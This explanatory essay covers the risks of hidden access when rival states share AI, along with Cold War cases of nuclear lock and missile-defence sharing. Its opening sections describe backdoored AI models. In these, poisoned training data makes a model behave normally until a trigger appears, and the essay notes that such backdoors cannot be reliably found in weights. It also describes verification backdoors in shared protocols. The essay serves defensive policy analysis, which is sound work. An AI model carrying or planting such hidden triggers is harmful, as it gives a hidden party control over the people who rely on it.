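# Trojan-horse risks when rival states export or share AI

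## What a recipient has to fear from shared AI

A Trojan-horse offer between rival states is an offer of technology that openly benefits the recipient but gives the supplier hidden access, control or leverage. The supplier is the state offering the technology, or a company from that state, and the recipient is the state that must decide whether to take it. The name comes from the wooden horse that the Greeks of legend left outside Troy with soldiers inside. Governments have faced this risk with telephone equipment, ciphers and weapons, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI) models, the chips that run them and methods for making them safe.

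Many such offers come from firms that want a sale. Others come from governments as confidence-building measures, which rival states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended war. The classic Cold War example is the hotline of 1963, a telegraph link between the American and Soviet leaders. Puscas writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Most such measures consist of talk, advance notice or observation, but Puscas also lists a United Nations commission's proposal that states transfer space technology, especially to developing countries.

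The case for sharing AI with a rival starts from self-interest. An AI system that fails in one country can do damage in another, so a state may gain when its rival's systems are safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes as its model American cooperation with Moscow on permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue that research into safety is separate from research into performance, so rivals can exchange datasets and safety tests and keep the performance work to themselves.

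Advances in safety cannot always be separated from advances in capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more capable.

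The United States and China have so far kept to light measures. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The measure closest to a technology transfer is a planned exchange of methods for testing models, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

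### The four fears

The most obvious fear is a hidden function. A backdoor is a hidden function, known to the supplier, that gives access or changes behaviour when someone triggers it. A kill switch lets the supplier disable the system remotely. A backdoor in ordinary software is a piece of code that a careful reader may find, but in an AI model it can be a behaviour that the supplier trained in. The supplier slips corrupted examples into the training data, and the model learns to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. NIST, the American standards agency, calls a stealthy attack of this sort a Trojan, and gives the example of self-driving cars that have learned to mistake certain stop signs for speed limit signs. Test drives past ordinary stop signs would not reveal the problem, however many the recipient ran.

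A recipient may also fear that the supplier will use the system to spy. The supplier might learn whatever officials enter into it, including documents, targets and questions, or whatever else the system can reach on the recipient's network. This may require a hidden function, such as code that sends copies abroad, but not if the system runs on the supplier's own computers.

Security engineers sort attacks on computer systems by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Puscas applies the same division to AI in *AI and International Security*. Spying damages confidentiality, a backdoor that changes behaviour damages integrity, and a kill switch damages availability. The division leaves out dependence and exposure, because neither requires an attack.

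Dependence is the recipient's need for the supplier's continued updates, parts, service or permission. Even a supplier that was honest at the time of the sale can threaten to withhold the next update during a crisis ten years later, when the recipient may have neglected its own alternative. Inspecting the system can't rule this out, because the supplier has not yet decided what it will do.

Installing a new system exposes the recipient, because the engineers who connect it learn how the recipient's networks fit together, what defends them and what the recipient cannot do for itself. Bucknall and colleagues give two examples of exposure in safety research. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. Inspectors checking a data centre's claimed computing power can learn details of the hardware and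 the security systems around it. A state that asks for help with a particular safeguard also reveals to its rival that it lacks one.

### What the recipient can inspect

How far each fear applies depends on what changes hands.

| Form of sharing | Fears that apply | What the recipient can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | Exposure, if the recipient asks for help in applying it | Everything, since it builds the system itself |
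| Published method | Backdoor, as a deliberate flaw in the design; some dependence, if the supplier controls the standard | The full description, and its own attempt to reproduce the results |
| Source code | Backdoor or kill switch; spying; dependence on updates; exposure, if the supplier's staff install it | Every line, given enough time and skilled readers |
| Weights | Backdoor; spying, if the model can reach a network; dependence on newer versions; exposure, if the supplier's staff adapt it | Every number, and the model's behaviour in any test, but not reliably what the numbers mean |
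| Hosted model | All four, with spying and dependence the worst | The answers only |
| Chips | All four, with dependence the worst | Samples, by testing them or taking them apart |

Unlike a general idea, a published method can contain a backdoor, a flaw that its author knows about and its readers do not. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility for verification, the set of techniques by which states would check each other's claims about AI. A state that helped design such a technique could leave a "verification backdoor" in it and later feign compliance. They propose developing the technique in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. They still rate shared protocols among the safer subjects for rivals to cooperate on, since agreeing on a procedure gives nobody access to anybody's systems. They also warn that states push international standards that suit themselves, but consider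 serious misuse the exception.

A recipient that has a program's source code, its human-readable text, can build the running program itself instead of trusting a finished copy. Governments already share code for testing AI. An international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise with Inspect, a British package, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing frameworks like these probably give away no sensitive information, but they note that a collaborator could tamper with shared infrastructure. In practice, labour limits inspection, because large programs run to millions of lines and a competent saboteur will make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake.

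A recipient can possess all of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and still not understand the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a recipient can run it on its own machines with no connection to the supplier. That removes the remote kill switch and most of the opportunity for spying, but it does not remove a trained-in backdoor, because nobody can yet reliably work out from billions of numbers what a model will do with an input that no tester has tried. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor.

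A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the recipient uses it over a network. The supplier therefore receives every question the recipient asks. It can also replace the model overnight or end the service, and it needs no secret mechanism to do either. The recipient can test the model as often as it likes, but a clean result is weak evidence about later answers, because the supplier may have replaced the model since the test.

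A recipient can at least take apart some of the chips it owns, but a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and finding nothing wrong in a sample does not show that the rest of the shipment is safe. The chip also runs firmware, built-in software that the supplier writes and may later update. Keeping the data centre disconnected from outside networks makes spying difficult, but the recipient still depends on the supplier for spare parts, supporting software and the next generation of chips.

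Suppliers also have worries, and Bucknall and colleagues list the danger that cooperation will improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. A supplier that hands over weights cannot take them back, but it keeps control of a model it hosts. For an advanced system, the recipient will therefore tend to want the weights, which the supplier is least willing to give. RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China and keep to topics such as incident reporting. A recipient would have little to fear from such limited cooperation, but it would also gain less.

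The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, addresses a similar difficulty in arms control. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may supply its own aircraft for the other side to use. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for a recipient to run a shared method on its own chips, with code it has built itself.

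### When an offer is worth its risk

Since a recipient can seldom prove an offer clean, it has to decide under suspicion. A simple rule, the acceptance condition, sets the benefit against the fears. The recipient should accept when

B > pL + D

where B is the benefit of the technology, p is the recipient's estimate of the probability that a hidden function exists, L is the loss if the supplier uses it, and D is the cost of dependence. The product pL is risk in a familiar sense: NIST, as Puscas reports, defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The whole is ordinary expected-value arithmetic, useful for seeing what a disagreement is about. No ministry need decide this way.

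Exposure during installation is a drawback for the recipient whether or not the system is clean, so it is subtracted from B at the start instead of having its own term. B should also include any harm the recipient would suffer without the system. Puscas quotes the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, on the need to balance the risks of AI against the risks of not using it.

As an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, let B = 10, p = 0.05, L = 300 and D = 2. Then

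pL + D = 0.05 × 300 + 2 = 17

which is more than 10, and the recipient refuses. It refuses even though it thinks the offer is 95% likely to be clean. A supplier that knows its product is honest may take this as an insult, or as proof of bad faith, when the recipient's suspicion is in fact mild and the possible loss is large.

Now suppose the recipient isolates the system by cutting it off from outside networks and keeping it away from anything vital, and this reduces L to 100. The right-hand side falls to 5 + 2 = 7, and the recipient accepts, even though it trusts the supplier no more than before (p is still 0.05). Isolation also reduces the benefit, because an isolated system misses updates and can do less. In this example, accepting remains the better choice as long as the recipient loses less than 3 units of benefit.

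Inspection works on p instead. Rearranging the condition gives the highest suspicion at which the recipient can still accept:

p < (B − D) / L

Without isolation that is 8/300, or about 2.7%, so an inspection has to bring p down from 5% to below 2.7%. Suppose that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that they detect a hidden function, if there is one, with probability d. After a clean report, p falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), and the recipient can accept the system if d is above roughly 48%. Inspection can therefore be useful even though, as War on the Rocks rightly stresses, it offers no guarantee. If L is ten times larger, as it might be for a system close to nuclear weapons, d has to reach about 95%. It is easy to overestimate d, because inspectors measure their skill on backdoors that colleagues have planted for practice, while a hostile supplier will choose one that it expects them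 to miss.

Isolating or inspecting a system does not necessarily reduce the harm from depending on its supplier. If that harm outweighs the benefit, the recipient should refuse even a system it knows to be clean, unless it can find a second supplier, stockpile parts or win the right to make its own copies.

A supplier's assurances hardly change a recipient's estimate of p, because a dishonest supplier would give the same ones. A visible motive does more to lower the estimate. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a leading state may share technology when doing so serves its own interests, and a recipient that can see what the supplier gains from an honest gift has less reason to suspect a hidden motive. The supplier's fear of discovery also lowers the estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the United States to refrain from aggression that would drive rival nations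 off the platforms where developers share machine-learning resources. If a rival found one American backdoor on those platforms, it would have reason to raise its estimate of p for every later American offer.

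## American offers of nuclear weapon locks to Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad

For a nuclear weapon lock, the loss L in the acceptance condition is close to the worst a state can suffer, because a hidden function could leave the recipient without a deterrent when it needed one. Some American officials and scientists have nonetheless wanted rival powers to have such locks since the early 1960s, because a missile fired by a rogue officer does as much damage as one fired on orders. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares attempts to share the technology with the Soviet Union (1961–63), China (1990–99), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007). He argues that rivals can share a simple safety technology even if they barely know each other, but can share a complex one only if their scientists already have ties.

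### How the lock changed

The United States invented these coded locks, permissive action links (PALs), originally because of concerns about its own allies. In the 1950s it stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some within easy reach of the host countries' troops. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American soldiers and allies as the people the locks were meant to stop. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons in Europe, over the objections of generals who resented the implied distrust and feared that a lock might fail in wartime.

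A PAL therefore lets a distant authority stop the people holding a weapon from using it. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system, so Ukraine could guard the weapons but not fire them. Any state offered a PAL by a rival has to consider who else might have a code.

The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed. According to Bellovin, a thief could bypass these early devices, though with difficulty, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would exhaust them in about 28 hours.

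Later models limit the number of tries. The newest, Category F, has a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after too many wrong entries. With a hypothetical limit of ten tries, a thief would have a one in 100 billion chance of guessing the code. Cutting around the lock is also hard, because the designers bury it deep in the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant skin. Bellovin concludes that nobody can bypass a Category F lock, but he worked from public documents, without a security clearance, and admits that he knows nothing definite about the mechanism.

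This change determines what a supplier has to share. A competent engineer can build the early lock from a one-sentence description, but a late PAL has to fit the warhead around it. In 2007 a member of a cryptography mailing list suggested publishing an open-source PAL, since a nuclear state might not trust a device from Washington. Bellovin replied in *Open-source PAL* (2007) that the project would achieve little. He wrote that a circuit that keeps a bomb from arming is easy to make, but protecting the circuit against attack is hard and depends heavily on the design of the particular weapon. A published design would have addressed the fear of a backdoor but left the recipient with most of the engineering.

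### Moscow: a speech and some conversations

Americans first tried to share the idea of the locks with Moscow, without supplying any hardware. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, hoping Soviet officials would copy the idea. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, a series of informal meetings where scientists from both blocs discussed how to avoid nuclear war.

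Moscow had little to fear from a general idea, which Soviet engineers could use without telling anyone how their warheads worked. The Americans also had an obvious motive for sharing it, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would probably have been aimed at them. Moscow may also have welcomed the news because the Soviet leadership was, in Bellovin's words, "extremely afraid of the Germans", and locks on the American weapons in West Germany made it harder for German officers to fire them.

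It is less clear whether the speech achieved anything. Ding counts the case as a success, after which the Soviet Union adopted its own locks. Bellovin writes that Moscow declined the technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring to have people watch other people, with the armed forces, the KGB and a political officer each having a part in controlling the weapons. Both accounts can be true if Soviet engineers took the idea, built their own version at their own pace and saw no need for an American one. The locks on the weapons in Ukraine prove that Moscow had the technology by 1991, but not that it got the idea from McNaughton.

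### Beijing: a request refused

With China the roles were reversed, as China asked for the locks and the United States suspected a trick. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Hecker wanted the cooperation to succeed and still thinks it was right, which may have shaped his account, but he is unusually frank about how little the two sides managed to do.

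The connection began in 1964, when two young physicists, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai and Ray Nix, later of Los Alamos, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and for the next sixteen years acted as a go-between for the laboratory and China's weapons scientists. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos travelling as a private citizen, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Agnew, the first Westerner to go there, walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse. He also brought back a request from his hosts for help with PALs.

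The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused the request, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Hecker reports that Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted. The department's legal reason was also doubtful. The treaty bars its nuclear members from giving weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but its ban on helping others make weapons covers only states that had not exploded one before 1967, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law was a stronger obstacle, though a president who wanted to help could have looked for a way around it.

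The request came up again in the 1990s, but the reason for refusing was different. Lewis's short article *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the New York Times reporters David Sanger and William Broad, who wrote that the Clinton administration feared China would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. That worry makes more sense for a modern PAL than it would have for a combination lock, because explaining how to bury the device in a warhead reveals some of the warhead's design.

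The Chinese laboratories took a considerable risk of exposure. In June 1990 they hosted five Americans at Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three of the five had links to American intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew it. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused. Ding counts nine laboratory visits over the decade.

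Hecker went to China twice in 1994. Before the second trip, he and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what the Chinese arsenal seemed to lack. They judged that China had built its weapons for reliability and kept them safe mainly by careful handling. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive around the core could produce a nuclear yield. They also did not seem to use the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely. Hecker and his colleagues added that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs.

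If Russia had helped China with the safety or security of its weapons, the American refusal would have denied China only an American supplier. But the evidence for such help is thin. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992, but the Russian publications that Hecker cites deal mostly with weapons-related science and hardly mention safety or security.

In October 1994 Hecker led a Los Alamos team to Mianyang, the main Chinese weapons laboratory. The team's hosts talked openly about their work and showed particular interest in making weapons safer. They did not mention that China was testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week. Hecker recommended a programme that would start with basic science, where trust is easiest to build, and include weapons safety.

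The State Department approved only work on non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised every contact. Hecker writes that most of these officials were worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories ran workshops and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. But the approved topics mattered little to the Chinese weapons designers. Hu Side, who headed the Chinese laboratory, later said that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on them. The Los Alamos scientists lost touch with the people who had asked about PALs.

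The laboratory programme ended in 1999 with a report by a congressional committee under Christopher Cox, which accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. According to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023), the committee also alleged that China was using the programme itself to gather intelligence. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that spying had taken place and that China had obtained classified information about American warheads. It judged that China was more likely to have used this information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for safety before cutting them off. Scholars at Stanford University found some of the committee's facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted.

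China then broke off contact with the laboratories. When the Bush administration tried to revive it a few years later, General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The American official handling the matter persuaded his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that the letter mattered so much because the Chinese public had believed the Cox report, and the scientists who had built the country's weapons were now seen as thieves even by friends and relatives. Successive administrations refused to write that the cooperation had been beneficial, and the programme never resumed.

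Some contact continued outside government. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford ran workshops with Chinese nuclear specialists on dirty bombs, smuggling and North Korea. Brandt and Hecker say the organizers largely avoided the problem of leaking technology by discussing threats and what a security system would need to do about them. The organizers assumed that China could build whatever equipment it decided it needed, an approach close to McNaughton's.

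### Islamabad: the kill switch

American officials debated at least twice whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), once after its nuclear tests in May 1998 and again after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. According to Sanger and Broad, as quoted by Lewis, many of the government's nuclear experts favoured the offer because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorist groups. The State Department and others replied that the transfer would violate both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law.

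Pakistan instead received about $100 million worth of equipment and training, which Lewis (2010) sums up as "guns, guards and gates" in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*. The equipment, none of which went inside a warhead, included intrusion detectors, gate monitors that detect radioactive material, and systems for tracking it. Sandia, another of the American weapons laboratories, trained some 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others. Pakistan also received help with a scheme for vetting the people who handle the weapons.

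Pakistan limited its exposure by having the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after the arsenal, take delivery of the equipment and distribute it. The Americans did not know where it ended up, and they could not visit the nuclear sites or meet the staff who worked there. Those terms can work for simple equipment such as an ordinary gate monitor, but not for a modern permissive action link (PAL), because its designers have to know the weapon they are fitting it to.

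Accounts differ on which side refused to go ahead with sharing the locks. Sanger and Broad report that the Bush administration decided it could not legally share them, and that the Pakistanis suspected a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn off Pakistan's weapons anyway. In the other version, Pakistan refused. Ding writes that Pakistani officials asked only for the concept, while the Americans wanted to know how the warheads were designed. To Islamabad, that request could look like an attempt to gather intelligence.

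These versions contradict each other less than they seem to. If the administration believed the transfer was illegal, it had no reason to press Pakistan for an answer. Pakistani officials had no reason to contest the legal opinion if they would have refused an American lock anyway. Either obstacle would have been enough to prevent the transfer. Pakistan never received an American PAL, so it cannot have examined one and found something wrong with it.

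The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan than for China. Pakistan first tested a weapon three decades after the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty counts it as a state without nuclear weapons and bans helping it to make them. It could be argued that a lock does not help anyone to make a weapon. Lewis also points out that determined administrations have got around such restrictions before, citing Richard Nixon's, which advised France on warhead safety in the 1970s although France had not signed the treaty. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because France had tested in 1960, before the cut-off date, so the ban did not apply to helping it.

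No public evidence shows that anyone in Washington planned a kill switch, but the fear of one could still have been reasonable. An American PAL already accepts several kinds of code, including some that disable the weapon, and a recipient who had not built the device could hardly be certain that the manual listed them all. Using such a code from a distance would have been harder. Operators enter PAL codes at the weapon or through a cable, so the supplier would have needed a concealed receiver or an accomplice on the spot. That made p low, but L was the country's whole deterrent, so even a low p could have justified the fear. Pakistan could also make its own lock, so the benefit B of an American one was only the difference in quality between the two.

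Lewis suspects that the kill switch got more attention than it deserved and that Pakistani officials may have worried more about giving away ordinary secrets. Pakistan relies on hiding the number and location of its weapons to protect them from a first strike. If its leaders believed that talks with the Americans had revealed the locations, they might rush to assemble and disperse the weapons early in a crisis with India, which is when theft or unauthorized use is most likely. They might even keep a few assembled weapons off the books. Pakistan's distrust of an offer meant to make its arsenal safer could therefore make the arsenal more dangerous.

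Pakistan built its own locks. Its officials have called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs, and the journalist David Sanger named them PakPALs. Lewis doubts that they deserve the name. From published descriptions, he infers that the crew arms the weapon by entering a code from the cockpit or the missile launcher, an arrangement that a thief who removed the weapon might be able to bypass. If so, Pakistan's locks are closer to the early American device than to the late one, roughly as one would expect of a country that had the concept but no help with the engineering.

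### Russia: help without handing over a design

Cooperation with Russia went deeper. Hecker first visited the Russian weapons institutes in 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Their staff were short of money, and Washington feared that weapons or material would go missing. The laboratories began with research they could discuss openly, such as using explosives to generate powerful electrical pulses for fusion experiments. In 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, under which their specialists shared technical information on protecting warheads from accident and theft. Ding follows the exchange until 2007.

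Both countries still had secrets to keep, and the participants found ways of helping each other without revealing them. Ding highlights one method, called "negative guidance", which the Americans had first used with France. The recipient's experts describe what they intend to build, and the supplier's experts indicate only when they are on the wrong track, without providing a design. Lewis similarly writes that the Americans told their French visitors "in general terms" whether they were going in the right direction.

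This approach has a great advantage for a recipient that fears a Trojan horse, because the recipient builds the device itself, from its own parts and drawings, and the supplier has no opportunity to hide anything in it. A dishonest adviser could still approve a design that he knew to be weak, but the recipient can test its own work instead of relying on his word. The supplier also reveals very little with each answer.

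The drawback is that the recipient has to reveal its plans before anyone can comment on them. The French experts apparently disclosed a good deal about their warheads. Lewis presumes that Pakistan was unwilling to share its designs or offer the people who could discuss them.

Other workarounds depended on how the programme was run. The scientists could start with harmless subjects and move on to sensitive ones as they got to know each other, and Hecker credits basic research with opening the way to more delicate work on security. The scientists also had more freedom than the six-agency committee later allowed in the programme with China. When Los Alamos staff saw the plans for China, they complained to Hecker that the programme would look nothing like the Russian one.

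### Do ties between scientists explain the outcomes?

Ding's thesis fits three of the four cases well. The idea of a lock reached Moscow when American and Soviet weapons scientists hardly knew each other. Pakistan, where ties were weak and the technology was complex, got fences and training. Russia got detailed advice after its scientists had formed ties with the Americans. But the cases also differ in other ways, which complicates the comparison.

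| Case | What there was to share | Ties between weapons scientists | Ban on helping others to make weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Slight, through Pugwash | The treaty did not yet exist | Idea passed on; its effect is disputed |
| China, 1990–99 | A modern lock | Growing, then cut off | Did not apply | No PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | A modern lock | Weak | Applied | Equipment and training, no PALs |
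| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced warhead safety and security | Strong | Did not apply | Technical exchange, with negative guidance |

China is the hardest case for the thesis. By 1994 its weapons scientists had been exchanging visits with Los Alamos for years and had shown the Americans more than any outsider had seen before, but they still did not get PALs. Ding can answer that these ties were too new and too shallow for such a complex technology, and Hecker's account of how the official programme cut the designers off from each other supports this. But in that case Washington had kept the ties shallow, and trust between the laboratories was partly a result of the political decision to cooperate as well as a cause of it. The Cox report cannot be the whole explanation, since both refusals came years before it.

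The law explains less about American refusals to share the locks than officials claimed. It was a real barrier to helping Pakistan. The treaty argument against helping China was weak, and the Clinton administration would have worried about revealing American designs whatever the treaty said. The legal objection seems to have mattered most where officials already had other reasons to refuse.

The size of the arsenal may matter as much as the strength of the ties between scientists. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and had some 41,000 weapons at its peak, so Russia could let an American expert learn something about one warhead without putting its deterrent at risk. Hecker also says the two sides worked as peers. Pakistan had perhaps a hundred weapons and relied on hiding them. Even if Pakistani scientists had worked with Sandia for ten years, their generals would have had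 good reason to keep the designs secret.

There is little support for a last explanation, that Washington held back because a state with safer weapons might keep them closer to use. Sanger and Broad's officials talked about the law and American secrets instead. The argument is more useful for judging whether the refusal did any harm, since there is American evidence that locks can lead a state to keep weapons closer to use. Bellovin writes that the generals who had opposed PALs changed their minds once they saw that locked weapons could go nearer the front line, where Soviet troops might capture them but could not fire them. Pakistan normally kept its warheads in pieces in guarded stores, and a reliable lock might have encouraged commanders to leave them assembled. Lewis, who thought that assembling weapons in a crisis was more dangerous than theft in peacetime, saw no need to give Pakistan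 detailed PAL designs and wanted the United States to work on preventing the crisis.

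## Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union

President Ronald Reagan offered to share a missile defence system with Moscow before anyone had built it, whereas coded locks already existed when Americans first proposed sharing them. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which he announced in 1983, was a research programme to find out whether the United States could shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that even an imperfect defence would let Washington strike first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived, and that weapons in orbit might also hit targets on the ground.

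### Geneva: open laboratories

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, argued about SDI for most of a session in Geneva on 20 November 1985. According to the American minutes, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), Reagan said that whichever side developed a working defence would share it. Until then, he offered to let Soviet scientists visit American laboratories to see that nobody there was building offensive weapons. Gorbachev would accept open laboratories only after a ban on space weapons. He also doubted that Reagan was sincere about sharing, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

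Gorbachev also said that researchers would probably find things they had not expected, which weakened the case for the laboratory visits. A visitor can see a laboratory's current work, but not what a later government will do with the results.

Gorbachev demanded to know why Reagan would not believe him when he said that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that no individual could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Gorbachev could have made the same good argument against Reagan's offer to share missile defence.

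### Washington: a promise without a plan

Reagan seems to have meant his offer, because he told his own advisers the same thing in secret. On 12 June 1986, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986), he proposed to "share SDI with the world". His written guidance after the meeting, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, said that each side would invite the other to watch its tests, neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed on missile cuts, and each would share its system once the tests had shown that it worked. Reagan added that he thought the Soviet fear of an American first strike was genuine.

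Reagan's officials had no plan for sharing missile defence. James Baker, the treasury secretary, asked at the June meeting whether the United States would share it before giving up its ballistic missiles, and the minutes record no direct answer. A list of five tasks from about the same time, in the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, starts with securing enough support in Congress for SDI to outlive the administration. The last task is to "figure out a way to share the benefits" with the Soviets, as the president wanted.

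In December 1985 George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, suggested a concrete scheme in which the two countries would jointly control the defences in space. In July 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, reported the findings of a government study in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. The study found that joint control might let the Soviets secretly interfere with the system so that it would not work when needed, or teach them how to defeat it. The Americans therefore also feared a Trojan horse, but one in which the recipient would sabotage the system.

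Poindexter also said that any other scheme would have to be proof against circumvention and countermeasures, protect American intelligence sources and comply with American policy on technology transfer. That policy restricted what the Soviet Union could buy from the United States, and those restrictions had made Gorbachev doubt the offer.

### Reykjavik: the milk factories

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the American record in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan offered on the first afternoon to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Late in the session he suggested that both countries go ahead with their own research, and that the Soviets could hand over their solution if it turned out better.

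Gorbachev answered that he could not take Reagan's offer seriously. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", so sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained. *Reagan's Parting Shot* in the Los Angeles Times, relying on the New York Times, reported a shorter version of Gorbachev's complaint, that Washington would not even share oil and gas technology.

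Reagan raised the treaty again the next morning. According to the National Security Archive's record, he said that America would share out of self-interest, because the technology would not be a threat if everyone had it. The talks broke down that evening over testing, when Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev says that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he cut his missiles while the Americans tested a shield in space and got it ready to deploy.

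A more believable offer to share might not have saved the summit. Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily, but that he would struggle to persuade his people and allies to accept arms cuts while the United States undermined the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He may have been bluffing about the military side, but the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* also identified the political problem, arguing that large cuts without limits on SDI would expose Soviet leaders to the charge of endangering the country.

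### Why the promise was cheap

Gorbachev suspected that the United States would never share its missile defence technology, and that the promise to do so would meanwhile make an American build-up look harmless. Pakistani officials had a different fear, that an American lock would contain a kill switch. The acceptance condition, B > pL + D, does not cover Gorbachev's fear because it assumes that the supplier delivers.

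To include it, let q be the recipient's estimate of the probability of delivery, and let B now stand for the benefit after subtracting the risk of a hidden function and the cost of dependence. Let H be the harm to the recipient if it keeps its side of the bargain and the supplier does not. The recipient should accept when

qB > (1 − q)H, or equivalently q > H / (B + H)

With invented values of B = 10 and H = 30, Moscow would have had to be more than 75% sure of delivery, or more than 90% sure if H were 90.

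Reagan's best argument was that H would be small. Under his last proposal at Reykjavik, neither side could deploy defences until both had eliminated their ballistic missiles, so the shield would have no Soviet missiles left to stop. The argument is serious if both sides complete the disarmament. But if the agreement had collapsed in its seventh year, the United States might have had a well-tested shield while the Soviet Union had less than half its arsenal. Both American drafts also halved all strategic weapons, including bombers, in the first five years but eliminated only ballistic missiles in the second five. Reagan did say during the session that he would be happy to abolish all nuclear weapons.

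The order of events made the offer worse for Moscow, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its missiles before the United States shared the defence. In the public account that the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces, Reagan explained that observed tests would come first, then the elimination of missiles, and then the sharing.

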